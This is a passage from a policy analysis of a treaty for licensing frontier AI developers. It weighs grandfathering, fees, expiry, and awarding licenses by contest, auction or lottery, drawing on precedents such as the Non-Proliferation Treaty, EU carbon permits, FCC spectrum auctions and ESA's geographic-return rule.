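Bostrom also compares the inequality of ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96 worldwide, while stock ownership today scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Open investment is slightly less unequal, but both numbers are very high, and Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence.

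The host government could also hurt shareholders by banning exports or seizing the company. Bostrom therefore suggests treaty guarantees and data centers in several countries. The data centers could be built to shut down unless enough governments kept sending them a coded signal. These measures would make a seizure less attractive, but having more data centers would give inspectors more sites to visit and spies more places to attack.

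Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. If there were only one, the United States could require a license and give it only to the approved company. Open investment could therefore be a condition for holding a license, but states would still need another way to choose who gets it.

### American and Chinese companies

American negotiators may object to company-held licenses because Chinese companies are less independent of their government than American companies are. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations to assist state intelligence work, and many large companies have Communist Party committees. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. In practice, the Chinese state might control a license held by a Chinese company, while an American licensee could refuse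 its government's requests.

Chinese negotiators could reply that the American government has plenty of power over companies too. Bostrom describes how it controls defense contractors without owning them: it is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, places its staff in their facilities and can force them to put government orders first. Since 2025 it has also bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and acquired a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some company decisions. In June 2026 it took two Anthropic models off the market without owning any of the company.

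Anthropic can fight the Defense Department in court and criticize it in public, which a Chinese developer would find much harder to do to the People's Liberation Army. But a lawsuit can easily last longer than a model stays at the frontier, so an American company may give in to an order that it would eventually have defeated.

The treaty would work better if its rules depended on what governments can order companies to do rather than on who owns the shares. It could count each license against the state that can give the licensee orders, and hold that state responsible for military use whether the licensee is a ministry or a listed company. It could also require licensees to tell the licensing body about any government order that changes how they train or release a licensed model. The US and Chinese governments would dislike that rule and would probably demand an exception for military operations.

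## Giving the first licenses to existing developers

When a licensing treaty takes effect, some developers will already be building frontier AI. Grandfathering would give them the first licenses and leave everyone else to apply for whatever remains. Governments often do this despite philosophical objections, because it is harder to take away something people already have than to withhold it from the start.

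### How grandfathering would work

The treaty would need four rules:

1. A qualifying date. Only developers that had trained a model above the threshold before this date would count as existing developers.
2. Proof of prior activity. A company could show training logs, chip inventories and cloud bills, which inspectors could check against each other. It should also have to show that it is still active, or a company that trained one large model and then lost its researchers could claim a license and sell itself to the highest bidder.
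3. The type of license. An automatic license gives the developer full rights as soon as it proves its past activity. A provisional one lets it carry on for a limited time under temporary conditions.
4. A deadline for meeting the full entry criteria, after which a provisional license lapses.

Even with grandfathering, negotiators would have to choose among developers. Ten of the sixteen developers compared earlier (six American, three Chinese and one French) are known to have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, but the caps worked out earlier ranged from three to six. If each of the ten ran an independent risk of 0.1% a month for 18 months, the total risk would be 16.5%, compared with 8.6% for five developers. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would shorten the list but might exclude Anthropic, which used less than that for most of its 2026 models.

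### Why states might accept it

The main argument for licensing existing developers first is that a treaty would depend on the leading states and companies more than they would depend on it. The United States would be very unlikely to sign an agreement that shut down OpenAI's research on the first day, and China would be just as reluctant to shut down its own companies' research. A developer refused a license might also continue in secret.

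Existing developers also have staff who know how to train and test frontier models. If the developers lost their licenses, some of these people would take their knowledge to countries outside the treaty. The developers already hold dangerous model weights, and these need guarding whether or not the developers may train new models.

The argument that existing developers are already secure is only partly right, because none of the sixteen could clearly show that it both protects its weights well and submits to regular outside evaluation. Like the earlier argument against sudden change, this one supports a transition period but not a permanent place for existing developers.

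### The nuclear cut-off of 1967

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains a well-known qualifying date. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, with China having first tested a device in October 1964. Any other state that joined had to promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

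Two of the five recognized states, France and China, joined only in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. A guaranteed place may be necessary to get a leading state to join, but it is not always enough.

Later entrants had no way to gain the same status. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 and could have joined the treaty only by giving up the option of nuclear weapons. Changing the definition required an amendment, which any recognized nuclear power in the treaty could block. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991.

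India did fairly well by staying out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted it from their ban on civilian nuclear trade with countries that do not accept full inspections. A large country left out of an AI treaty might reasonably conclude that it should build its own frontier models and wait for a similar exemption.

The date also damaged the treaty's legitimacy. Jaswant Singh, later India's foreign minister, titled a 1998 article *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone, partly because the five had not kept their promise to work toward disarmament. Still, the resentment has not destroyed the original treaty, which its parties extended indefinitely in 1995. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have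 them by the 1970s, though alliances and the cost of a weapons program probably explain much of the difference.

A fixed cut-off date would probably be harder to maintain for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nearly 60 years after the nuclear cut-off, only four states outside the original five have nuclear weapons. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold a year, four new developers could reach today's frontier within months of one another, each with a government asking why it was too late to get a license.

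### Europe's free carbon permits

Under the European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, companies must hand in one permit for each metric ton of carbon dioxide they emit, and the total number of permits is capped. Governments had to give away at least 95% of the permits from 2005 to 2007 and at least 90% from 2008 to 2012. Most went to existing plants, based on their past emissions.

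Power companies then raised their prices as if they had paid for the permits. Suppose a plant needs one permit for each megawatt-hour of electricity and could sell that permit for €20. Using the permit means giving up €20, even if the permit was free, so the company counts the €20 as a cost when it sets its price. If the price rises by €16, customers pay €16 more per megawatt-hour, and a company that got its permit for free keeps the money.

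*CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that German and Dutch power companies passed on between 60% and 100% of the value of their permits. *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets* (Fabra and Reguant, 2014) found a rate above 80% in Spain. For heavy industry, the consultancy CE Delft estimated extra profits of about €24 billion between 2008 and 2014. This estimate is less firm than the evidence on electricity, because it depends on assumptions about how far each industry could raise its prices and was commissioned by an environmental group that opposes free permits.

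From 2013 most power companies had to buy their permits, and governments planned to auction 57% of all permits between 2013 and 2020. Manufacturers kept many free permits because they said they would otherwise lose business to foreign rivals. A 2023 reform would phase out free permits for products such as steel and cement between 2026 and 2034, and some industries would have received them for 29 years by 2034.

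Free AI licenses would not make AI cheaper either, because prices under a cap depend on how many companies compete. Take the textbook market used earlier, with its cost of $10 per customer, and suppose each $1 off the price brings in another million customers:

| Licensees | Price | Yearly profit per company, before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $33 | $506 million |
| 5 | $25 | $225 million |
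| 6 | $23 | $165 million |

If six developers would operate when there is no cap, a cap of three licenses is worth an extra $341 million a year to each company that gets one, and a cap of five is worth about $60 million. A company that received its license for free would keep all of this money.

### How a qualifying date can start a race

If negotiators announced a qualifying date a year away, every company that wanted a license would try to cross the threshold in time. Renting the roughly 2,900 H100 chips needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would cost only about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Under a cap of three, even a 10% chance of a license would be worth about $50 million a year. A startup that could never compete with OpenAI might still try, hoping that a larger company would buy it for its license.

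Developers already near the frontier would have a different reason to hurry. If the treaty ranked them by the size or ability of their largest model, a developer that spent a month on safety testing before the cutoff date could miss out on a license. Suppose five developers each normally run an independent risk of 0.1% a month. If the announcement attracted five more developers and doubled everyone's monthly risk, the total risk over the year before licensing would rise from about 6% to 21%.

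Setting the cut-off date in the past removes the reward for training new models, because they would be finished too late to qualify. The cut-off in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was 18 months old when states began to sign. But talks take time, and developers may train new models during them if they expect the cut-off to fall between the start of talks and the signing. The negotiators should therefore announce on the first day that only models finished before that day will count.

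Companies also have to believe that the date won't move. If the startup thought there was a one-in-four chance of a later date, its 10% chance of a license would be worth about $12.5 million a year, and the training run would still pay for itself in just over a year. A higher compute threshold would discourage such gambles. Matching the largest run on Epoch AI's list, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would cost nearly $700 million at the same rental price. But a high threshold also favors companies that used a lot of compute over those that used it efficiently.

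Even a cut-off date in the past leaves room for favoritism, because negotiators know whom each date would admit. The word "grandfathering" comes from one such case, Louisiana's constitution of 1898, which exempted men from its literacy and property tests if they, their fathers or their grandfathers could vote on January 1, 1867, before Black men in the state could. By Epoch AI's estimates, a cut-off of January 1, 2024 for frontier AI licenses would have admitted only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Inflection. A cut-off one year later would also have admitted Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and two Chinese companies, Zhipu and ByteDance, so China would presumably insist on the later date.

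Repeated grandfathering would restart the race to train bigger models. Neuhoff, Keats Martinez and Sato warned in 2006 that if European governments based later rounds of free permits on recent emissions, companies would gain by emitting more. If AI licenses came up for renewal and went to the developers with the biggest recent models, licensees would likewise gain by training bigger ones.

### The dispute over "regulatory capture"

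Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Accusations of capture are common in American arguments about AI law because the companies asking for rules are also the market leaders. A cap on the number of licenses, with places reserved for existing developers, would help these companies more than anything they have requested, though none of them has proposed it.

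David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objected after Amodei published five principles for legislation in November 2026. Sacks said that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that companies that make many small custom models cannot absorb them (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

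In the textbook market, if complying with the rules cost each company $150 million a year, six companies could cover the cost and a seventh would make a loss. If it cost $300 million, only four could survive, so a regime with no formal cap would have fewer developers than one with a cap of five.

How far this applies to Anthropic's plans depends on which companies those plans cover. Sacks had complained in October that a bill Anthropic had drafted, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Anthropic's June proposal and California's law are both less strict with smaller companies, so Sacks's objection is stronger against a licensing treaty that used compute alone to decide which companies to cover. But as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long warned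 that small models can also be dangerous, especially ones that users can download and modify.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, shares the suspicion but wants more government enforcement. Sacks, by contrast, has said that safety is up to the developers and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Amodei's first essay on pacing, from September. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", which already does the testing it wants the law to require of others. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

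Karpf is especially doubtful about evaluators who work inside the companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but bank supervisors are backed by the threat of heavy government penalties. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay to apply for one eventually. This would be a serious problem under grandfathering, because inspectors would have to decide whether a provisional licensee that might later hire them had met the full criteria. The licensing body could pay inspectors well and bar them from working for a licensee for a few years afterward.

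In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has long supported regulation, even when people accused it of regulatory capture, and has tried to put "prudence over profit". In his November essay, he adds that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also argues there that responsible companies can pull their rivals toward better practices, and admits that this works better when they are in the lead.

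The November essay partly answers Karpf's objection, because it proposes binding law that would let the government block training. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. A company that only wanted to protect itself would probably prefer one weak national standard.

Anthropic's conduct gives the critics some support. In October *Politico* published the draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill in Congress and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to *Anthropic wants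 AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the bill after safety advocates protested.

Anthropic has also adopted a weaker rule for itself than the one it wants for the industry. Amodei suggests that the law make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The difference may be innocent, since a company that waits alone loses ground to rivals that don't. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors did not expect the plan to hurt the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

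Sacks and Hashim could both be right, because a rule can be too expensive for a startup to follow and still be too weak to stop a dangerous model. Existing developers should give evidence about what is technically possible, but should not draft the entry criteria or choose the qualifying date.

### Provisional licenses, fees and expiry

States could give existing developers time to adjust without giving them a permanent advantage. Suppose a treaty caps the number of licenses at five and sets a qualifying date before the talks began. It could offer three provisional licenses to existing developers, at least one of them American and one Chinese, and leave the other two for a later round open to everyone. The three would still have to be chosen, but missing out would matter less because a company could soon apply again.

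A provisional license could last a year. The licensee might have three months to admit inspectors and six months to secure its weights, and could not start a training run larger than any of its previous ones until it had done both. For standards that are hard to define in advance, the licensing body could borrow from Europe's later permit rules, which based free permits on the most efficient tenth of plants. It could require every licensee to match the best practice among them, such as the access Anthropic gives its outside evaluators.

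The deadline would work only if missing it had consequences. If all three licensees missed it, the licensing body would face great pressure to extend it, since enforcing it would stop licensed frontier development in both the United States and China. Separate penalties for each requirement would be more credible. For example, a company with poorly protected weights could lose permission to train larger models but continue its safety research.

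A fee would recover some of the value of a free license. Under a cap of three in the textbook market, each company could pay up to $341 million a year and be no worse off than with six competitors and no cap. The fee would not raise prices for customers, because a fixed fee does not change a company's most profitable price. In practice, nobody knows what a license is worth, and the companies would have an incentive to understate it. A modest fee that rose each year would be a reasonable start, and the money could help newcomers meet the security requirements.

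Expiry is the most important of these conditions, and the treaty should include it from the beginning. The nuclear treaty has no procedure for ending the five states' special status, and the seabed's pioneer investors still hold contracts they signed 25 years ago. A grandfathered AI license could last three years at most, with no right to automatic renewal. The holder could then apply again on the same terms as everyone else.

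A company that expected to lose its license might rush to finish one last large model. The treaty could require a decision on the company's next license at least six months before the old one ended, and forbid the company from starting another large training run if it was not given a new license. The company would keep its existing models and could still sell them, so it would not necessarily go out of business.

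## Awarding licenses by contest, auction or lottery

If three existing developers received provisional licenses under a cap of five, two licenses would remain for an open round. Suppose six qualified companies apply. The licensing body could pick the two it judges best, sell to the two highest bidders, or choose two by lottery. The American government has used all three methods to assign radio frequencies.

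### Scoring applicants in a comparative hearing

In a comparative hearing, the regulator publishes its criteria and how much each one counts. Applicants submit evidence and challenge each other's claims, a panel scores them, and the losers can usually appeal. The scoring sheet below shows three imaginary applicants' scores out of 100 on each criterion.

| Criterion | Weight | Applicant A | Applicant B | Applicant C |
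|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing and oversight | 40% | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Security of model weights | 30% | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| Benefits offered to other states | 20% | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Adds a region without a licensee | 10% | 20 | 70 | 25 |
| Weighted total | | 70 | 69 | 69.5 |

A wins by half a point. If safety counted for 35% and benefits for 25%, B would win with 69.5 points against 67.5 for each of the others. If the extra five percentage points went to security instead, C would win with 70. All three sets of weights are reasonable, and a diplomat could work out which one favored their own country's applicant. Regulators normally prevent this by fixing the weights before anyone applies, but in frontier AI everybody already knows who the main applicants will be.

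The result is just as sensitive to the marks. With the original weights, C would win if the panel gave A 88 for safety instead of 90, and nobody can measure AI safety that finely. A weighted total also lets an applicant offset a safety problem with higher marks on other criteria, since 20 extra points for benefits make up for 10 lost on safety. Each criterion therefore needs a minimum mark.

### Selling to the highest bidder

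In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret offer. The highest bidder wins and, in the usual version, pays what it offered. In an ascending auction, the price starts low and rises until only as many bidders remain as there are licenses. The strongest bidder nearly always wins an ascending auction because it can outbid any rival. In a sealed-bid auction, it may bid too low in the hope of a bargain, which gives weaker rivals a chance.

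Writing on behalf of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), Kwerel and Strack (2001) argue for auctions in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* on the grounds that the company with the highest expected profits will attract the best financing and win, and that such companies generally serve customers best.

An auction could award a frontier AI license to the wrong company, because the bidder with the highest expected profits may be the less careful one. Suppose two developers would each earn $10 billion from a license before safety costs, and an accident would cost the developer $50 billion and everyone else $5 trillion. The careful developer spends $3 billion on safety and has a 0.1% chance of an accident, while the careless one spends $1 billion and has a 1% chance. Counting only its own losses, the careful developer can bid up to $6.95 billion and the careless one up to $8.5 billion, so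 the careless one wins. If they had to pay for all the damage, the careful developer could still bid up to $1.95 billion and the careless one would not bid. But no company could pay $5 trillion, and no insurer would cover it.

Auctions also tend to select optimists. If a license is worth $1 billion to any of five bidders, and their estimates of its value have random errors with a standard deviation of $200 million, the highest estimate will be about $233 million too high on average. A bidder that doesn't allow for this will lose money if it wins, which economists call the winner's curse. Kwerel and Strack think the harm falls mostly on investors, since a bankrupt phone company's network can pass to a new owner. An AI developer close to bankruptcy might instead cut its safety spending or release a model too early.

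### Drawing lots

A lottery is the simplest method. The regulator checks that each applicant qualifies, gives it a number and draws the winners in public. Equally qualified applicants get equal chances, and applicants have no scoring weights to lobby over.

A lottery that is cheap to enter compared with the value of a license attracts applicants who only want to sell the license. If qualifying cost $14 million (the earlier estimate for renting enough chips to reach 10^25 FLOP) and a winner could sell its license for $500 million, entering would be profitable on average until there were about 36 applicants per license. A ban on selling licenses would help only if it also covered selling the company that held one.

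### How the United States awarded radio licenses

*Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) recounts how American regulators began using comparative hearings in 1927. Applicants competed to show that they would best serve the "public interest", a loose standard that left officials plenty of discretion. Hazlett thinks regulators kept using hearings for so long partly because this discretion over free licenses gave officials influence over what broadcasters aired. A government that wanted influence over AI developers might like hearings for the same reason.

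In the early 1980s the FCC had to award two cellular telephone licenses in each of 734 local markets. It held hearings for the 30 largest markets. Even there the contest was sometimes a formality, because phone companies serving the same area often settled among themselves and submitted a single application, according to the FCC. Congress refused to allow auctions, so the FCC used lotteries for the remaining 1,408 licenses.

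The lotteries drew nearly 400,000 applications, or about 280 for each license. Applicants were supposed to prove that they had the money and skill to build a phone network, but firms known as application mills produced the engineering plans and financial documents for them. Hazlett reports that the lotteries probably wasted between $500 million and $1 billion, or roughly $1,300 to $2,500 per application. Some winners wanted only to resell their licenses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026). An AI lottery that accepted a published safety framework as proof of competence would probably have the same problems, particularly now that a language model can draft one in minutes.

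Congress authorized auctions in 1993. The first, in July 1994, sold ten nationwide licenses for $617 million after 47 rounds of bidding over five days. By August 2023, the FCC had held 100 auctions and raised more than $233 billion (FCC 2023).

The agency also awarded licenses faster. The FCC (1999) told Congress that the process took an average of:

- 720 days with hearings
- 412 days with lotteries
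- 233 days with auctions

The FCC was promoting its auctions at the time, and the three averages cover different kinds of licenses. But GAO's *Telecommunications* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, also found that auctions took less than a year, while hearings took more than 18 months. In the latest auction, applications were due on February 11, 2026, and the FCC announced 196 days later, on August 26, that it had granted 199 of the 200 licenses, according to its *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau Grants Auction 113 Licenses* (2026). The auction drew only 19 applications, partly because bidders must put down a deposit.

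Delay would matter more for AI. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls about threefold in 233 days and about 34-fold in 720, so the models proposed at the start of a slow hearing would be obsolete by the time the panel compared the plans.

High revenue is weaker evidence for auctions than it looks. *A Welfare Analysis of Spectrum Allocation Policies* points out that rules favoring monopoly make licenses more valuable but leave the public worse off. In the textbook market used earlier, bidders would pay up to $506 million a year for each of three licenses, about $1.5 billion in total. Five licenses would raise at most $1.1 billion a year, but customers would pay $25 instead of $33. If auction proceeds went to states without licenses, those states would have a financial reason to support a tighter cap on licenses.

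### Europe's 3G auctions

In 2000 and 2001, several European governments auctioned very similar licenses for third-generation (3G) mobile phone networks. Klemperer (2001), in *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, compares the results:

| Country | Format | Bidders | Licenses sold | Revenue per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ascending | 13 | 5 | €650 |
| Germany | Ascending | 7 | 6 | €615 |
| Italy | Ascending | 6 | 5 | €240 |
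| Netherlands | Ascending | 6 | 5 | €170 |
| Austria | Ascending | 6 | 6 | €100 |
| Switzerland | Ascending | 4 | 4 | €20 |
| Denmark (2001) | Sealed bids | 5 | 4 | €95 |

Britain had four existing phone companies and five licenses, so at least one newcomer had to win, and nine newcomers bid. The Netherlands copied the format but had five existing companies for its five licenses. Most newcomers saw no point in competing and joined forces with the existing companies. The one that did bid, Versatel, stopped after a rival threatened in a letter to sue it for damages if it continued. In Switzerland, the government allowed last-minute deals, and the field shrank from nine bidders to four in the week before the auction. The four winners paid little more than the minimum price.

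Bidders can also collude without meeting. During the German auction, Vodafone-Mannesmann ended several bids with the digit 6, apparently to suggest that the six remaining companies should stop bidding and split the licenses. Before the Austrian auction, the largest phone company said publicly that it would be satisfied with two of the 12 blocks of frequencies if the other five bidders behaved similarly. They did, and the bidding ended soon after it began.

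Some of the differences in revenue came from falling telecom shares, which lost more than a third of their value between the British and Swiss auctions. Klemperer also helped design the British auction, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. But he predicted the Dutch problem, and Denmark earned nearly double most forecasts by using sealed bids after the market had collapsed. A newcomer also beat one of the existing Danish companies.

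An AI auction would have few bidders, and they would all know each other well, much as in the Netherlands and Switzerland, so sealed bids would be safer. Another option is Klemperer's "Anglo-Dutch" design, in which the price rises until there is one more bidder than licenses, and the remaining bidders then make sealed offers.

### When the bidders are states

A phone company bases its bid on what it expects a license to earn. A government bidding for an AI license may also want to keep it from a rival, and it can pay with tax revenue. Klemperer (2002) suggests that even in the 3G auctions, some companies may have cared about outdoing their competitors as well as about profit.

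*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) analyzes sales that harm the losing bidders. Suppose a single AI license is worth $50 billion to the United States and $40 billion to China, and each would count the other's victory as a $100 billion loss. If the only alternative is a win for the rival, the United States will pay up to $150 billion and China up to $140 billion. In an ascending auction, the United States wins at about $140 billion. It ends up about $90 billion worse off than if nobody had received the license, and China ends up $100 billion worse off.

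The seller could earn even more by selling nothing. Each state would pay up to $100 billion to prevent a sale to the other, so the seller could collect as much as $200 billion. Jehiel and colleagues see a similar case in Ukraine, which inherited a large nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up. Other countries wanted to buy nuclear material or weapons. Ukraine agreed to give up its arsenal and received substantial payments from the United States and Russia.

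The example exaggerates the problem for a treaty that issues several licenses, because the two powers could each have one. They would also have a lot of influence over the licensing body. But each might still bid heavily for an extra license just to deny it to the other. Some states might not bid even if they cared about the result, a possibility that Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) analyze in *Strategic nonparticipation*. Britain, for example, might not bid against China, hoping that the United States would do so at its own expense.

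The treaty could provide for a separate auction for each major power's share, so that companies bid only against others from their own country. This would stop the United States and China from bidding against each other, but it would probably also eliminate any real competition in China, where the government could tell all but one company not to bid. The remaining company would then pay only the minimum price.

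### When a mistake can't be undone

Kwerel and Strack point out that resale can correct a bad award. If the wrong company gets a radio license, a better one can buy it. But the wrong company with an AI license might train a dangerous model or have its model weights stolen before it sells the license. The sale would not undo either harm, and without a new safety check, the license could go to an even less suitable company.

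The regulator may also be unable to take a license back. NextWave bid $4.7 billion in an American auction in 1996, then filed for bankruptcy in 1998 after paying only part of the price. The FCC canceled its licenses and auctioned them again in 2001 for $16 billion. A federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had no right to do this, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2003, according to eWeek's *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of NextWave*. The 200 licenses sold in June 2026 had been idle since bidders defaulted or withdrew their bids in a 2014 auction, according to the FCC (2026).

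Leaving radio frequencies unused wastes money, but leaving an AI license unissued may be much better than giving it to the wrong applicant. Suppose a good award brings a benefit of 1 and a bad one does 100 times as much harm. The licensing body should then make the award only if it is more than about 99% sure that the applicant is safe, since the break-even point is 100/101. It can still issue the license later, so a mistaken delay does less harm than a bad award, unless the applicant would go ahead without a license. The rules for a contest, auction or lottery should therefore allow some licenses to go unissued.

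### A safety test followed by a contest or an auction

A hybrid procedure could keep unsafe applicants out before anyone compares scores or bids:

1. Every applicant pays a deposit and takes the same safety test, based on inspections rather than documents alone. Anyone who fails is out, however much it offers.
2. If no more applicants pass than there are licenses, all of them receive one and any left over stay unissued.
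3. If too many pass, the licensing body applies any limit on licenses per state. It then chooses among the rest by a contest scored only on safety, or by a sealed-bid auction whose proceeds go to states without licenses.
4. Winners receive their licenses only after they have paid and inspectors have confirmed that nothing important has changed.

How well this works depends mostly on the test. Suppose ten developers apply for three licenses. Five are careful, with an independent catastrophe risk of 0.1% a month, and five are careless, with a risk of 1%. The test passes 90% of the careful developers but also some of the careless ones, who always bid more than the careful ones. The average chance of a catastrophe over 18 months would be:

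| How the licensing body chooses | No test | Test passes 1 in 5 careless developers | Test passes 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 42% | 19% | 9% |
| Lottery | 25% | 12% | 7% |
| Perfectly accurate safety contest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the test that screens applicants is poor, an auction undoes much of its benefit, because any careless developer that passes outbids the careful ones. The choice of method matters much less when the test is good. A contest is best if the panel can tell careful developers from careless ones; otherwise it does no better than a lottery and takes longer.

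A contest might also encourage developers to become safer than the test requires. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction in which developers in effect bid with safety. The regulator rejects models below a minimum standard and rewards those that exceed it by more than their rivals do. Developers pay to make their models safer whether or not they win a reward. In the paper's experiments, the auction raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler rules. But such a scheme needs a trustworthy measure of safety, or developers will compete to look safe and hide their accidents.

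Requiring bidders to pass a safety test would make an auction less competitive. Italy removed two weak bidders before its 3G auction, and Klemperer thinks they might have pushed the others to bid more if the auction had used sealed bids. A licensing body that depended on the proceeds would be tempted to pass a doubtful applicant to raise the price. The people who run the safety test should therefore have no stake in the revenue.

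The best choice is probably a safety contest with a lottery for close results, because no one can yet measure AI safety well. If the panel's marks are reliable only to within five points, applicants A, B and C in the first example are tied, and drawing lots among them would be more honest than giving A the license for a half-point lead. The winner could still pay a fee to raise money for states without licenses. Fixing the fee in advance would prevent the most reckless applicant from winning by offering more.

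## Shared licenses for groups of smaller states

Canada and the Netherlands would each have little chance against OpenAI or Huawei in a contest or auction for a frontier license. Several states like them could apply together for a pooled license and hold it jointly or through a company they owned.

### Why states would apply together

The main reason for smaller states to share a license is cost. Almost any government could afford one training run above 10^25 FLOP, but keeping up with the leaders costs far more. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together will probably make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. Separate national projects of a few billion dollars each are very small by comparison.

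Partners could also fill gaps in one another's applications. Britain has experienced inspectors, Canada has plenty of hydroelectric power, and the Netherlands has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines that no other company can yet replace. Five governments together could guarantee payment for damage from a much larger accident than one could alone.

Pooling also helps with fairness, because a country that couldn't use a fifth of a license can still own a fifth of a project. If the United States and China took equal numbers of licenses under a low cap and left one over, a pooled license might be the only kind available to other states. The licensing body should then stop members of a pool from sponsoring other applicants. Otherwise France, for example, could own part of the pooled license and sponsor Mistral for another.

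### What the partners would have to settle

1. Contributions. Payments could depend on national income, on expected use or on what each state offers. The partners also have to decide who pays if the cost doubles.
2. Votes. With equal votes, the smallest contributors could spend the others' money. With votes in proportion to payments, the two or three largest could decide everything.
3. Site. The host gets the jobs and the power plants, and its police could seize the chips.
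4. Staff. Hiring only the best researchers might leave some members with nobody inside the project.
5. Security clearance. Governments normally vet their own citizens, so the project would be only as secure as its most careless member allowed.
6. Access to the finished model. Each member could receive a copy of the weights, or all of them could use a single copy remotely.
7. Exit. Britain put about £1.2 billion into Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, and lost access to its encrypted service by leaving the European Union. A pooled license should state in advance what a departing member keeps, and make clear that it can't train frontier models on its own.

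### How the European Space Agency returns money as contracts

The European Space Agency (ESA) has 23 member states. According to ESA, about 20% of what they pay is compulsory and depends on GDP, and the rest goes to programs that each state chooses to join. Each member's companies receive contracts roughly in line with its payments, a rule known as geographic return.

JAXA's *Annex V*, the Japanese space agency's copy of the industrial rules in ESA's founding treaty, defines the measure that ESA uses:

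return coefficient = (country's share of the value of all contracts) / (country's share of all contributions)

If Belgium pays 5% of the budget and its companies win 4% of the contracts, its coefficient is 0.8, compared with an ideal of 1. ESA gives more weight to technologically interesting contracts, so a euro for designing an engine can count for more than a euro for pouring concrete. It calculates the coefficients every quarter and reviews them formally every three years. If a country is below the minimum, which can't be set lower than 0.8, ESA's director general must first propose a remedy within the normal procurement rules. If the shortfall persists after a year, the remedy takes priority over those rules.

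A company that leads a bid therefore chooses subcontractors partly by nationality, and ESA audits companies to check which country the work really benefits. A surplus in one program can't make up for a shortfall in another, so bidders have to work out the mix of nationalities again each time. ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* says that the agency spends much time and effort on meeting these requirements.

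Members of the European Space Agency (ESA) achieve geo-return coefficients of between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as "Fundamental"*. Governments therefore have a good reason to pay, since most of the money returns to their own countries. Aschbacher (2025), who runs ESA, reports in *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting* that members promised €22.3 billion in November 2025, 31% more than in 2022. Worry about Europe's security probably explains part of the increase.

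The rule also has drawbacks. SpaceNews reported that heads of national space agencies and company executives at an industry conference said it makes Europe's Ariane 6 and Vega C rockets less competitive, but they did not want to abolish it. European rockets would be expensive under any rule, however, because they have far fewer commercial customers than American ones. ISPI (2025), an Italian research institute, argues that the rule keeps ESA from choosing the most capable suppliers, scatters the supply chain and is hardest on small firms. *Building a European competitive edge in space* (des Dorides, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) points out that ESA takes about 33 weeks to process a contract, compared with 18 at NASA. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to geographic return.

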